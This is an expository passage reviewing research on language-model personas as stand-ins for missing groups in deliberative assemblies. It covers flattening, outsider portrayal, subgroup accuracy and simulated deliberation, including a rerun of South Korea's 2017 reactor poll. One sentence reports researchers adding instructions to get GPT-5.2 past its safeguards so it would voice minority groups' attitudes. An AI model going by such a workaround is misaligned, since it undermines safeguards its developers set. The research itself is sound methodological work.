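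Two of the three models spread their answers more widely than the real respondents did. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge on this sensitive subject, but hedging would normally bunch answers in the middle. On a question about whether a strong leader should be able to ignore parliament, flattening was severe, with variance ratios between 0.32 and 0.46. The random forest's ratio was 0.20 on the same question, so flattening is not limited to language models. Methods that predict the most likely answer tend to leave out unusual ones.

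In other tests, extra information helped little. Peng and colleagues replaced each twin's full record with a summary about a tenth as long and got very similar results. Verasight added voting records, an opinion on tariffs and a newer model to its personas, and some estimates improved while others got worse. Most of this information had little to do with the questions. For example, a nurse's scores on 19 personality tests are less useful for predicting her view of night buses than the time she finishes work and how she gets home.

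Relevance may also explain why the interviews by Park and colleagues improved accuracy over demographics alone so much more than the 500 survey answers did. The interviews raised relative accuracy from about 71% to 85%, while the survey answers raised accuracy on the new questions only from 0.746 to 0.748. Two hours of conversation may reveal more about a person than a long questionnaire, or the interviews may have covered more of the test's topics. Anyone building a twin can find out which by removing everything in the interview that bears directly on the test questions and scoring the twin again.

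### Choosing the test questions

An organiser can find a published score to support almost any view of AI proxies. A synthetic poll about Trump came within about two points of a real one, but the score was for the whole country and the model had information about each person's politics. When the questions were new and researchers scored individuals, digital twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of their human counterparts. Neither result transfers directly to a proxy for night-shift workers' views on buses.

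The organiser has to test the proxy on questions like those it will face. If the assembly is likely to ask about routes, fares and safety, the town could survey 200 workers on all three and give the model only the answers about routes. Its scores on fares and safety would then indicate how well it predicts opinions on topics missing from its data. The organiser should report each topic's score separately, because in a combined score a good result on safety, where nearly everyone agrees, could hide a poor one on fares.

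If the assembly has only one question and knows it in advance, the town should ask the workers directly. A proxy becomes useful when questions come up during the meeting that nobody thought to include in the survey. There are no held-out answers to those questions, so the organiser has to rely on how well the proxy did on other unexpected questions.

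## Testing how a proxy portrays minorities and the people who disagree within them

A proxy can score well on the night shift overall but badly on some of its workers. Suppose 20 of 200 surveyed workers have impaired vision, and the proxy gets 25% of their answers right and 75% of everyone else's. Its overall accuracy is still 70%. If the town is considering minibuses that people book through an app, those 20 are among the workers the town most needs to hear from.

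### Four ways to get a group wrong

Suppose night workers and day workers rate the main line from 0 to 10, and a proxy then answers for both groups. The table compares the real answers with those of three proxies, each of which makes one kind of mistake. The spread is the standard deviation.

| | Night workers' average | Day workers' average | Spread within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 6 | 5 | 3 |
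| Wrong group averages | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Exaggerated difference | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Flattening | 6 | 5 | 1 |

A survey of each group reveals wrong averages. Exaggeration widens the gap between the groups' averages, which is three points for the proxy and one for the people. This is easy to miss in town-wide figures, because the overall average is still 5.5 if the groups are the same size. Flattening leaves every average correct and shows up only in the spread, which for the proxy here is a third of the real one.

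The operator has to compare the spreads within each group. A proxy with a spread of 1 within each group and a gap of nearly 6 points between the groups would have the right spread for the whole town, even though it portrays the people in each group as nearly identical.

A proxy can avoid all of these errors and still speak as outsiders imagine the group would. It might say night workers want the main line because they are afraid of dark streets, which is what day workers would guess. The night workers might instead complain about a bus that leaves five minutes before their handover ends. To detect this, a researcher needs written answers from members of the group and from outsiders who try to answer as members would. The proxy is repeating an outside view of the group if its answers are closer to the outsiders' than to the members'.

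### Older, Mormon and widowed Americans

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares nine language models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center poll questions with those of 60 American demographic groups. To score each match, the researchers divided the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of answers by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1, so 1 means a perfect match. With no persona in the prompt, the models differed from the American public on most topics about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Every model matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, Mormons and widowed people. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match a little but solved none of these problems.

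Models that companies had tuned with human feedback tended to match the public less well. The score for how well a model matched very conservative Americans fell from 0.772 with the untuned model davinci to 0.661 with the tuned model text-davinci-003. For very liberal Americans, it fell from 0.768 to 0.711. The tuned model also tended to report a group's dominant view as if nearly everyone held it, putting approval of Joe Biden above 99%, for example. These models are long obsolete, but newer ones still present majority views as nearly unanimous.

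### Comparing members with outsiders

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested for outsider portrayal and flattening with 3,200 people. They chose 16 American identities:

- Black, White and Asian people
- women, men and non-binary people
- Black women, Black men, White women and White men
- Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z
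- people with impaired vision, people with ADD or ADHD, and people without disabilities

For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders imagined how a member would answer. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, each gave 100 answers to every question after being told to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America.

Everyone answered in their own words. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others were about political issues on which identity tends to matter, such as immigration and gun regulation, or about whether certain messages were offensive. The researchers then used six measures to see whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. One measure converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and finds the human answer in each set that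 is nearest to the model's.

For the question about life in America, six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity, and the corresponding counts were 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. The task of judging offensive messages showed no such pattern, probably because identity made little difference to those answers.

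When GPT-4 discussed immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". This reads like a sighted person's idea of what a blind person must think about.

The counts show how often the researchers could detect a difference, not how large it was. In many cases, the members' and outsiders' answers were hard to tell apart. Some participants also seem to have had a chatbot write for them. In a manual check, Wang and colleagues suspected this of 6 of the 100 outsiders who wrote as non-binary people and 2 of the 100 members. Two of the six measures are based on the nearest human answer, and a few chatbot texts among the outsiders' answers could badly distort both. But those two measures account for only 16 of the 48 political comparisons, so they cannot explain a count of 32.

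The evidence of flattening was more consistent. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than people did to every question. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. When the models answered as non-binary people, they often complained that others ignored their pronouns. One real participant used both "he" and "they" and found the matter complicated.

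### Where the errors come from

Wang and colleagues attribute models' tendency to portray groups as outsiders see them to the training text. A blind woman who writes online about buses rarely mentions that she is blind, so a model trained on her posts is unlikely to associate her views with blindness. Text containing the phrase "a blind person" is often written by somebody else. Some groups have also written little that a model could learn from. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that personas for religious, gender and political groups in Bangladesh performed much worse than real people's answers, though a lack of training text is only one possible reason.

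One of the remedies that Wang and colleagues tried also tests their explanation. Authors' names often appear beside their writing, so a name should lead the model towards text by members of a group. Replacing "a Black man" with "Darnell Pierre" often brought the answers closer to those of real Black men, and similar names worked for Black women, with a few exceptions. Names helped less for White men and women. This does not fit the explanation well, since the label "White person" produced the most outsider portrayal on the question about life in America.

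For flattening, Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the likeliest answer. This isn't quite right. Suppose 70% of the night workers in the training text prefer the main line, and the model gives that answer a probability of q. The usual training penalty is, on average,

penalty = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.7. A model that always predicted the main line would pay heavily for the other 30%. Learning to predict text therefore encourages a model to reproduce disagreement, at least where it has enough text to learn from.

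The later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot is a more likely cause. It rewards answers that raters prefer, and a model can earn that reward by giving the same safe answer every time. The low scores of the tuned models in the Santurkar study fit this explanation, although those models may also differ from the untuned ones in other ways.

The prompt can make the portrayal worse. If it says only that a worker is blind, the model is likely to mention blindness in every answer. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of writing a persona prompt on five openly available models. Some prompts stated race and gender outright, while others implied them with a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". Some presented the facts as an interview instead of telling the model who it was.

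Prompting with names and interviews produced fewer stereotypes and came closer to real survey answers. Personas of non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people were the most stereotyped. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

A surname can't indicate that someone works nights or has impaired vision, so for those groups an operator has to describe the person's circumstances. Telling the model not to overemphasize the identity may have little effect. In a small check with one identity and one question, Wang and colleagues added a reminder that being a Black woman was only one part of the persona's identity, and most of the models' answers hardly changed.

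They also tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of four measures. If an assembly only wants a wide range of ideas, it may not need personas based on identity. Personas with random details, such as a cat called George and a fondness for chicken and rice, produced the widest range for three of the four models.

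Models sometimes refuse to answer for a minority. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) had to add instructions to get GPT-5.2 past its safeguards against generating minority groups' attitudes. An operator should count refusals separately for each group, because discarding them or asking again until the model complies hides which groups the model has trouble answering for.

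### Rare combinations and reshuffled facts

Vendors often promote synthetic respondents as a way to reach groups that are too small to survey. Shor, Kennedy and Austin tested this in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026), using 30 policy questions and profiles of more than 17,000 Americans from a 2021 election survey. They found that models relied heavily on each person's party and used the rest of the profile much less accurately. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of support for a policy were off by an average of 18 points for Democrats and 30 for Republicans, but only 10 for the whole sample, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

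| GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates for | Respondents | Average error | Majority side right |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points | 27 of 30 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 27 of 30 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 25 of 30 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 15 of 30 |

Shor and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls substantially for rarer groups such as Black Republicans. The table only partly supports this. The model identified the majority view among Black Republicans only half the time, no better than chance, but its average error was slightly smaller for them than for White Republicans.

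Both results can be true if Black Republicans are more evenly divided. Suppose 30% of White Republicans and 55% of Black Republicans support a policy, and the model puts each figure 27 points too low. It reports 3% and 28%, so it has the right majority for White Republicans and the wrong one for Black Republicans. An assembly that wants to know which option a group prefers would be badly misled about the second group. (Some of the real majorities may also be wrong, since the margin of error for 121 people is about 9 points.)

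Shor and colleagues also shuffled the facts in each of 200 profiles into 100 random orders, without changing the wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate of support for one abortion policy ranged from 21% to 41% depending on the order. On 13 of the 30 policies, the highest and lowest estimates were at least 10 points apart. Most runs were much closer together, but an operator who runs a single order can't tell whether its estimate is one of the extreme ones.

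GPT-3.5 Turbo is very old now, and current models may be steadier, but the test is easy to repeat. The operator can shuffle the facts 20 times, then run one fixed order 20 times for comparison, because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt doesn't change.

### Ethnicity, age and religion in Singapore

A model can rely less on party in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Singapore. The study used 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to 214 questions from the World Values Survey. A model received a description such as "Chinese, Buddhist" and had to predict that group's most common answer. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time for groups defined by combinations of age, ethnicity and religion.

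The researchers also fine-tuned seven small open models on real answers from other subgroups. The training data included each age group, ethnicity and religion, but not the combinations in the test. The table shows the models' average accuracy for some of those combinations.

| Group | People surveyed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay, aged 35–44 | 41 | 38.1% | 56.9% |
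| Malay, aged 55–64 | 46 | 39.7% | 55.2% |
| Indian, aged 35–44 | 51 | 40.7% | 60.7% |
| Chinese, aged 45–54 | 298 | 43.1% | 63.8% |
| Chinese, aged 16–24 | 113 | 48.9% | 65.3% |
| Malay Muslim | 227 | 44.0% | 62.5% |
| Chinese Buddhist | 517 | 44.4% | 62.1% |
| Chinese Protestant | 327 | 49.4% | 67.0% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the models were better at imitating young, male, Chinese and Christian people. But the models did about as badly for Chinese Buddhists, the largest group in the table, as for Malay Muslims, so ethnicity alone does not explain the pattern.

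The training helped every group, but whether it made the models fairer depends on the measure. Tan and colleagues report that it narrowed the relative gaps in accuracy but widened the relative gaps in the size of errors. Across the combinations of age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the answer scale, and the smallest fell from 0.232 to 0.145. The difference between them shrank from 0.081 to 0.070 but grew from 26% to 33% of the larger error. An operator should publish each group's error, because a single fairness score can hide this mixed result.

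When the target is a group's most common answer, a model could score 100% and still reveal nothing about the Malay Muslims who disagree with most Malay Muslims, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. The target may also be wrong, because among 41 people the most common answer may be ahead by only one or two votes. The researchers checked that its lead was no narrower in small groups, but the same percentage lead is much less certain among 41 people than among 300. Some of the models' answers about Malays may therefore have been marked wrong when they were right.

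*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.4, could reproduce the disagreement in the same survey. The model was given 14 facts about each respondent and asked 27 questions about immigration and ethics. Its averages were fairly accurate, typically off by about 0.4 standard deviations, but its answers had only about 24% of the spread of the human ones. On eight questions, its answers did not vary at all. For example, every synthetic respondent rated benefits fraud 1, meaning "never justifiable", while real Singaporeans gave it an average rating of 2.5, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

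The main exception was homosexuality, where GPT-5.4 kept up to 70% of the spread. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a live public controversy. If so, it may reproduce disagreement mainly where people have argued in public. It might then understate night-shift workers' disagreements about buses, which have probably never reached the internet.

Proxies erase disagreement within groups, and they can also exaggerate the differences between them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tastes without distinction* that three models caricatured the differences in musical taste between American men and women and between racial groups. The Pew Research Center's synthetic respondents also exaggerated group differences.

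### When only 60 people answer

In Verasight's first test of synthetic respondents, Morris found an average error of 8 points for demographic subgroups. Morris and Leff put the errors for the smallest groups at up to 30 points. But a group that makes up 1% of a survey of 1,500 has only 15 members, and the margin of error on their real answers is about 25 points, so a gap of 30 points could come largely from sampling error in the survey.

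For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 60 respondents and an even split, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points. If a persona overstated blind workers' support for minibuses by 10 points, a comparison with 60 of them would miss the error about two times in three. The operator would need about 200 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Finding no significant difference in a small sample is therefore very weak evidence that a persona is accurate.

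Groups that are likely to be absent from an assembly are also likely to be absent from the survey used to test the proxy. People who work nights miss evening phone calls as well as evening meetings. Others may not speak the language of the questionnaire, or may distrust whoever sent it. The members of a group who do answer may differ from those who don't, and a larger sample does not correct that. These groups may also have written less of the text that models learn from, so both the proxy and the survey tend to be least reliable for them.

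Oversampling is the most direct remedy. If night workers are 5% of the town, an ordinary survey of 1,000 residents reaches about 50 of them. The town can recruit another 150 at random from shift rosters, then give each night worker less weight when it calculates town-wide figures. It should also look for people missing from the rosters, such as agency cleaners. In very small groups, the margin shrinks faster as the sample grows than the formula gives. If the town has only 120 blind night workers and surveys 60 of them at random, the margin is about 9 points, and surveying all 120 leaves no sampling error.

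Pooling across questions makes better use of a small sample. The operator could ask the same 60 people 20 questions about night buses and average the persona's errors, keeping the plus and minus signs, to see whether it leans towards minibuses. The margin of error on that average would be about 3 points if each person's answers were unrelated, but they tend to be correlated, and a correlation of 0.2 between questions raises the margin to about 6 points. The average can reveal a general lean, but not which questions the persona gets wrong.

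Dropping the signs of the errors would make personas seem to portray minorities less accurately simply because the survey reached fewer of them. On evenly split questions, even a perfect persona would appear to be off by about 5 points on average when compared with 60 respondents, but by less than 2 when compared with 600. To make the comparison fair, the operator can repeatedly draw 60 people from the majority and score the persona against each sample in the same way.

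Researchers can also pool across people with multilevel regression and poststratification, a common method that combines a small group's own answers with a prediction from similar, larger groups. Suppose 30% of 20 blind warehouse workers want minibuses, while data from other blind workers and other warehouse workers predict 60%. If the method weights the two equally, its estimate is 45%. That may well be the best available guess, but it is a poor standard to test a persona against, because it assumes some of the similarity that the test should check.

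Dividing a sample by several traits at once leaves few respondents in each group. The Singapore survey had two sexes, three ethnicities, six age groups and seven religious categories, which make 252 combinations with an average of about eight people in each, so nobody can test them all. The town could ask night workers which divisions matter for buses, choose two or three before it sees any results, and oversample those groups. It should then check whether the answers from the persona for blind warehouse workers match those workers' own, even if the personas for blind workers and for warehouse workers have both passed.

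A different check, which even a small group can manage, tests whether the persona portrays members the way outsiders imagine them. The operator collects short written answers from members, from outsiders who imagine being members, and from the persona, then shuffles them. Other members mark the ones that sound like an outsider wrote them. If they mark the persona's answers as often as the outsiders', the persona has failed, even if its percentages look accurate.

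### An imperfect voice or none

People who defend personas for missing groups often say that an imperfect voice is better than none, and they have a point. Without a persona, the people at an assembly still form a picture of the night shift, but nobody checks it. A persona puts a picture in writing so that somebody can test it, and it may raise a point that nobody present had thought of.

But this only helps if the persona adds to what the people in the room could have guessed. If it answers as an outsider would, the assembly hears its own assumptions repeated in the first person and may take them for confirmation. A fluent answer that begins "As a blind cleaner, I..." sounds like testimony, whereas people who guess for themselves usually know they are guessing.

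Wang and colleagues connect this to a long history of people speaking for others. Relatives and carers have often spoken for autistic people and argued for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma received less attention. These relatives and carers had personal knowledge of the people they spoke for, which a persona lacks. Wang and colleagues still accept that personas can supplement real participants, for instance in a pilot study or where taking part would expose people to distressing material.

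The defence works much better for raising arguments than for reporting opinions. The assembly can answer a persona's question about whether the minibus app works with a screen reader by making one phone call, and it loses little if the question turns out to be unimportant. But nobody in the room can correct a persona's claim that most blind workers are happy to book by app, and the people a mistake would harm are not there.

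Instead of using a proxy or leaving blind workers unheard, the organiser can usually phone ten of them, ask a local association for a statement, or postpone that part of the decision. If none of this is possible, the organiser can still ask about the screen reader without pretending that a blind worker raised it.

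## Testing whether a proxy changes its mind as people do

A proxy that matches the night shift's Friday survey may still be useless for forecasting considered opinion. Support for minibuses doubled from 30% to 60% by the end of Saturday, and the proxy's answers have to change as well. They can start at the wrong level of support, change by the wrong amount, or change for reasons unrelated to what people said in the discussion.

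In 2026, Jang and colleagues, mainly at the Korean university KAIST, tested six language models for all of these failures. The models included GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and the tests were opinion surveys, simulated discussions and a rerun of a real deliberative poll.

### Where the personas start

The 640 Korean personas first answered eight policy questions, which were taken from two national surveys and reduced to a choice between two positions. The answers of GPT-6-sol's personas differed from the real figures by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups, and by an average of at least 21 points in every group. Nearly all of them preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real people. 11% preferred tax breaks for families to cash payments, compared with 56% of real people.

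The personas were no better at reproducing differences between groups. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group supporting a position more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 and wrong in 51, with ten ties.

The personas also varied much less than real people. On three questions from the original questionnaire, they named their first and second choices from eight or nine options. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people from the same category. Adding written life stories didn't reduce the average error per question, which was 31 points with them and 30 points with demographics alone.

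A simulated assembly of these personas would therefore start out unrepresentative of the public. Jang and colleagues set that problem aside by choosing the participants in each discussion.

### Six personas in a room

Each room held six personas, three from each side according to their survey answers. Each persona spoke once per round for three rounds, in random order, and could read everything said so far. Before the discussion and after every round, the researchers asked each persona which position it was closer to and kept the answer out of the transcript.

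The discussions among GPT-6-sol's personas looked like deliberation. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides, the personas replied to one another more as the rounds went on, and most rooms that started evenly split ended with a clear majority.

The researchers then ran the same rooms as sealed monologues, in which each persona spoke for three rounds but saw only its own earlier turns. The table shows the average number of the six GPT-6-sol personas in a room that favored the first position at the end. In every room, three favored it at the start.

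| Question | Discussion | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Stronger penalties or voluntary action | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation or energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare or a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax breaks or cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier home loans or housing quotas | 5.70 | 5.55 |

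The rooms ended with nearly the same split whether or not the personas could hear each other. In five of the six models, the average difference was clearly smaller than half a persona. Asking the survey question three more times, with no speaking in between, changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers but left the rooms close to an even split. Most of the shift seems to have come from the personas' own speaking.

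This test is limited because most rooms ended almost unanimous. If a room reaches 6.00 in the monologue, discussion cannot push it higher. The question about penalties was the only one that initially divided GPT-6-sol's personas, and it shows the largest difference. When Jang and colleagues compared individual rooms instead of averages, they found that hearing others changed the final count by about 0.3 personas more than a rerun did, and by 1.2 on the penalties question. So other speakers do affect the personas, but they have little effect on the average final count.

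A proxy that changes its mind alone may still be realistic. The Australian jurors discussed earlier seem to have done much of their rethinking before the formal discussion, and Jang and colleagues had no human version of the sealed monologue for comparison. But given the control, the change can't be credited to the conversation. If a simulated nurse switches to minibuses after a simulated warehouse worker describes the walk from the last stop, the organiser should check whether the nurse also switches when nobody mentions the walk.

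The personas' initial views mattered surprisingly little. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms ended close together whether the six personas all began on one side, all began on the other, or were evenly split. With GPT-6-luna, rooms of six personas who all initially preferred a better curriculum ended with all six preferring more childcare. Six people who agreed with each other seem unlikely to talk themselves into the opposite view without hearing from anyone else.

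In 2024, Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar drift in simulated debates between partisans. The debaters moved towards the underlying model's own stance, whatever persona they had. The Korean results suggest that the personas matter too, because the drift was towards the answer most of them had given in the survey, which could be far from the model's answer without them. GPT-6-sol chose climate adaptation over energy transition only 1% of the time without a persona, and 19% of the time when told only that it was a Korean citizen. Its detailed personas chose adaptation 97% of the time, and the rooms ended almost unanimously for it. An operator can often find out where the rooms will probably end up by surveying the personas first, but this isn't reliable. Most of GPT-4.1-mini's personas preferred housing quotas, yet its rooms tended to end with a majority for easier loans.

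### Well-argued rooms where nobody moves

An organiser who reads one of these transcripts will probably find it impressive. Two other language models scored the discussions with parts of the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. It measures how well speakers justify their claims, whether they appeal to the common good and how respectful they are. The researchers added a score for replying to other people's points.

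These scores could not distinguish discussion from its imitation. The sealed monologues scored 2.15 out of 3 for justification, and the discussions scored 1.95. Rooms in which no persona changed sides scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect, against 1.25 for rooms in which 47% did. The personas in the frozen rooms also gave reasons for both sides more often. (Even the scores themselves are shaky. When two of the researchers rated a sample of turns for justification, their agreement was 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

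Personas changed sides less often when a single line in the first round told them which side they supported. About half of GPT-6-sol's personas changed sides without the line, and at most 1% did with it. In the other models, the line reduced the share to between 1% and 27%.

In another run, each persona opened by arguing for its assigned side, and none later switched sides. When the researchers hid a persona's own turns before asking for its position, 47% switched. Hiding an ally's turns had no effect. The model apparently kept its answer consistent with text already written under that persona's name.

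An operator can therefore make a proxy look open-minded or loyal by changing one sentence. How much the proxy changes its mind is partly a setting, so it is very weak evidence about the night shift unless somebody has compared it with how much real night-shift workers change theirs.

### Two reactors in South Korea

Jang and colleagues made such a comparison with a deliberative poll from 2017. South Korea's new president had promised to scrap two nuclear reactors under construction, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, on which work was 28.8% complete, but handed the decision to a public deliberation. According to the official report of the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 Public Deliberation Committee, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화 「시민참여형조사」 보고서* (2017), the committee surveyed 20,006 people and drew a panel of 500 from those willing to take part, of whom 471 completed a three-day session in October. When they had to choose, 59.5% were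 for resuming construction and 40.5% for halting it.

For each model, the researchers created 498 personas from the records of people in the first survey, so that the personas matched the panel on initial opinion, sex and age. They gave the model each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion. The personas answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. The table shows the percentage who favored resuming construction among those who chose a side.

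| | First survey | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the panel decided. The no-change baseline forecast 57.0% and missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the models missed by 10.1 to 28.6 points.

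That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the baseline uses the panel's real first answers and the models had to guess them. Adding each model's shift to the panel's real starting point tests the shift alone. DeepSeek's share rose by 1.9 points overall, which gives a forecast of 58.9%. That is 0.3 points off, although DeepSeek's own final figure was the least accurate of the six. The same calculation gives errors of 3.7 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 5.0 for GPT-6-sol and 17 to 48 for the other three.

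One model in six, DeepSeek, beat the baseline on the size of the shift. With six attempts at one question, that could easily be luck. DeepSeek's share also moved differently from the panel's. It rose by 5.3 points after the reading and fell by 3.4 during the discussion, while the panel's rose by 2.3 and then stayed the same.

Sealed monologues ended within 9 points of the discussions in every model, and in four of the six they ended closer to the real panel than the discussions did. Telling each persona which side its real counterpart had taken in the first survey helped, raising the final figures to between 43.2% and 53.8%, but the personas were mostly copying what they were told. When that side contradicted the view a persona had reached after reading the summaries, the persona still ended on the side it had been given at least 88% of the time. The baseline, which uses the same first answers,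 was still more accurate.

### The undecided third

The panel's figures look almost flat, which makes the no-change baseline hard to beat. The first and last percentages describe different sets of people, though, because they exclude everyone who had not chosen a side, which was 35.8% of the panel at the start and 3.3% at the end. The committee's report shows where everyone ended up when they had to choose, as percentages of the whole panel.

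| First answer | Ended for resuming | Ended for halting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | 34.4 | 2.2 | 36.6 |
| Halt | 5.3 | 22.3 | 27.6 |
| Undecided | 19.7 | 16.1 | 35.8 |
| **Total** | 59.5 | 40.5 | 100 |

Only 7.5% of the panel switched sides, while more than a third made up their minds. Those who made up their minds split 55 to 45 in favor of resuming. Everyone else was divided in a similar proportion, so the overall percentage hardly changed.

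Including undecided people changes how the models compare with the baseline. The baseline assumes that nobody changes their mind, which would leave 35.8% of the panel undecided at the end, so its total variation distance from the real result is about 33%. When Jang and colleagues let the personas reserve judgement, all six models beat the baseline, with distances between 13% and 29% after discussion. This was mainly because most of their undecided personas picked a side, as most undecided panel members did.

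However, pollsters have long simply divided undecided voters in the same proportions as everyone else. Applied to the panel's first survey, this rule gives a forecast of 57% for resuming and 43% for halting, a distance of about 4% from the actual split. Two random samples from the same population would differ by about 3%. The rule looks especially good here because these undecided people happened to split like the rest, but it uses no model. An operator who picks the baseline after seeing the results could make the six models look useful or worthless.

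The flat total also hides large movements by age. These percentages for resuming again count only people who had chosen a side:

| Age | First survey | After discussion | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 38 | 56 | +18 |
| 30s | 32 | 51 | +19 |
| 40s | 41 | 43 | +2 |
| 50s | 69 | 61 | −8 |
| 60 and over | 85 | 78 | −7 |

Kim Ji-hyung's statement as committee chair, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문* (2017), says that support for resuming construction rose in every age group. This is also true, because Kim's percentages include the undecided. Among people over 50, both sides gained from the undecided, but the smaller side gained proportionally more.

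Within age groups, the no-change baseline is off by about 11 points on average, so a good proxy could have done much better. The figures are rough because fewer than half of the panel's members in their twenties had picked a side at first, which leaves a few dozen people. Jang and colleagues report scores by group only for the first survey. In that survey, the models correctly identified the more supportive of two groups in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, though their percentages were off by 10 to 32 points. The direction was right much more often than in the national surveys, perhaps because these personas included a political party.

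As the panel's support for finishing the reactors grew, its support for reducing nuclear power in the long run also rose, from 45.6% to 53.2%. About 19% of the panel wanted both. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, notes that the Japanese press reported the result as a rejection of the phase-out. Isozaki argues that the panel wanted less nuclear power but judged that the country could not switch to alternatives straight away. A model that infers a person's vote on the reactors from their general attitude to nuclear power will get such people wrong. This might partly explain why all six models ended up against the reactors, but the study did not test this.

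### Who made the argument

How a proxy treats the other speakers affects whether it reacts to a discussion as a person would. Jang and colleagues gave each Shin-Kori persona one argument against the position it had taken after reading the summaries. They varied only the label saying where the argument came from. The table shows the percentage of personas that switched to the argument's side.

| | Own last turn | No source | Expert | Another participant |
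|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93 | 75 | 34 | 18 |
| GPT-6-luna | 92 | 91 | 76 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91 | 43 | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81 | 36 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 85 | 42 | 16 | 11 |

The researchers conclude that the models discount what peers say. In every model, an argument was less persuasive when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source. This seems to be the opposite of what a simulated deliberative poll needs, since Westwood found that personal arguments from other participants predicted people's opinion changes in such a poll better than anything else measured.

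But nobody ran the label test on the Korean panel, and real people might also trust an expert over a stranger at their table. The 18% may not be too low, either. About 12% of the panel members who started on one side ended on the other after weeks of reading and three days of discussion, so GPT-6-luna's 57% after one statement looks far too high.

The strangest result is in the first column, where most personas abandoned their position when the prompt attributed the opposite argument to them. A person would be more likely to object that they never said it. The personas' behavior is a practical risk for a delegated agent, because an error in the record of its earlier statements could reverse the position it takes next.

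### When the model already knows the result

A model's training data may include published deliberative polls, just as it may include published surveys. When asked directly about this poll, with no persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction.

Jang and colleagues therefore ran the simulation again with an invented plant, "Garam units 1 and 2", and removed the date. No model's final figure came more than 2 points closer to the panel's, and three moved further away. The researchers conclude that knowledge of the outcome does not explain the mismatch. That must be right, because such knowledge should have moved the models' figures towards the panel's, but they ended up on the other side.

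The rerun also suggests that the real names may have been making some models look better. Final support for resuming was 45.0% with the real names and 18.7% with the invented ones for GPT-6-luna, and 36.9% and 20.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5. In five of the six models, support was already lower with the invented names in the first survey, before the personas had read or heard any arguments, though in two of those five the gap had closed by the end of the discussion.

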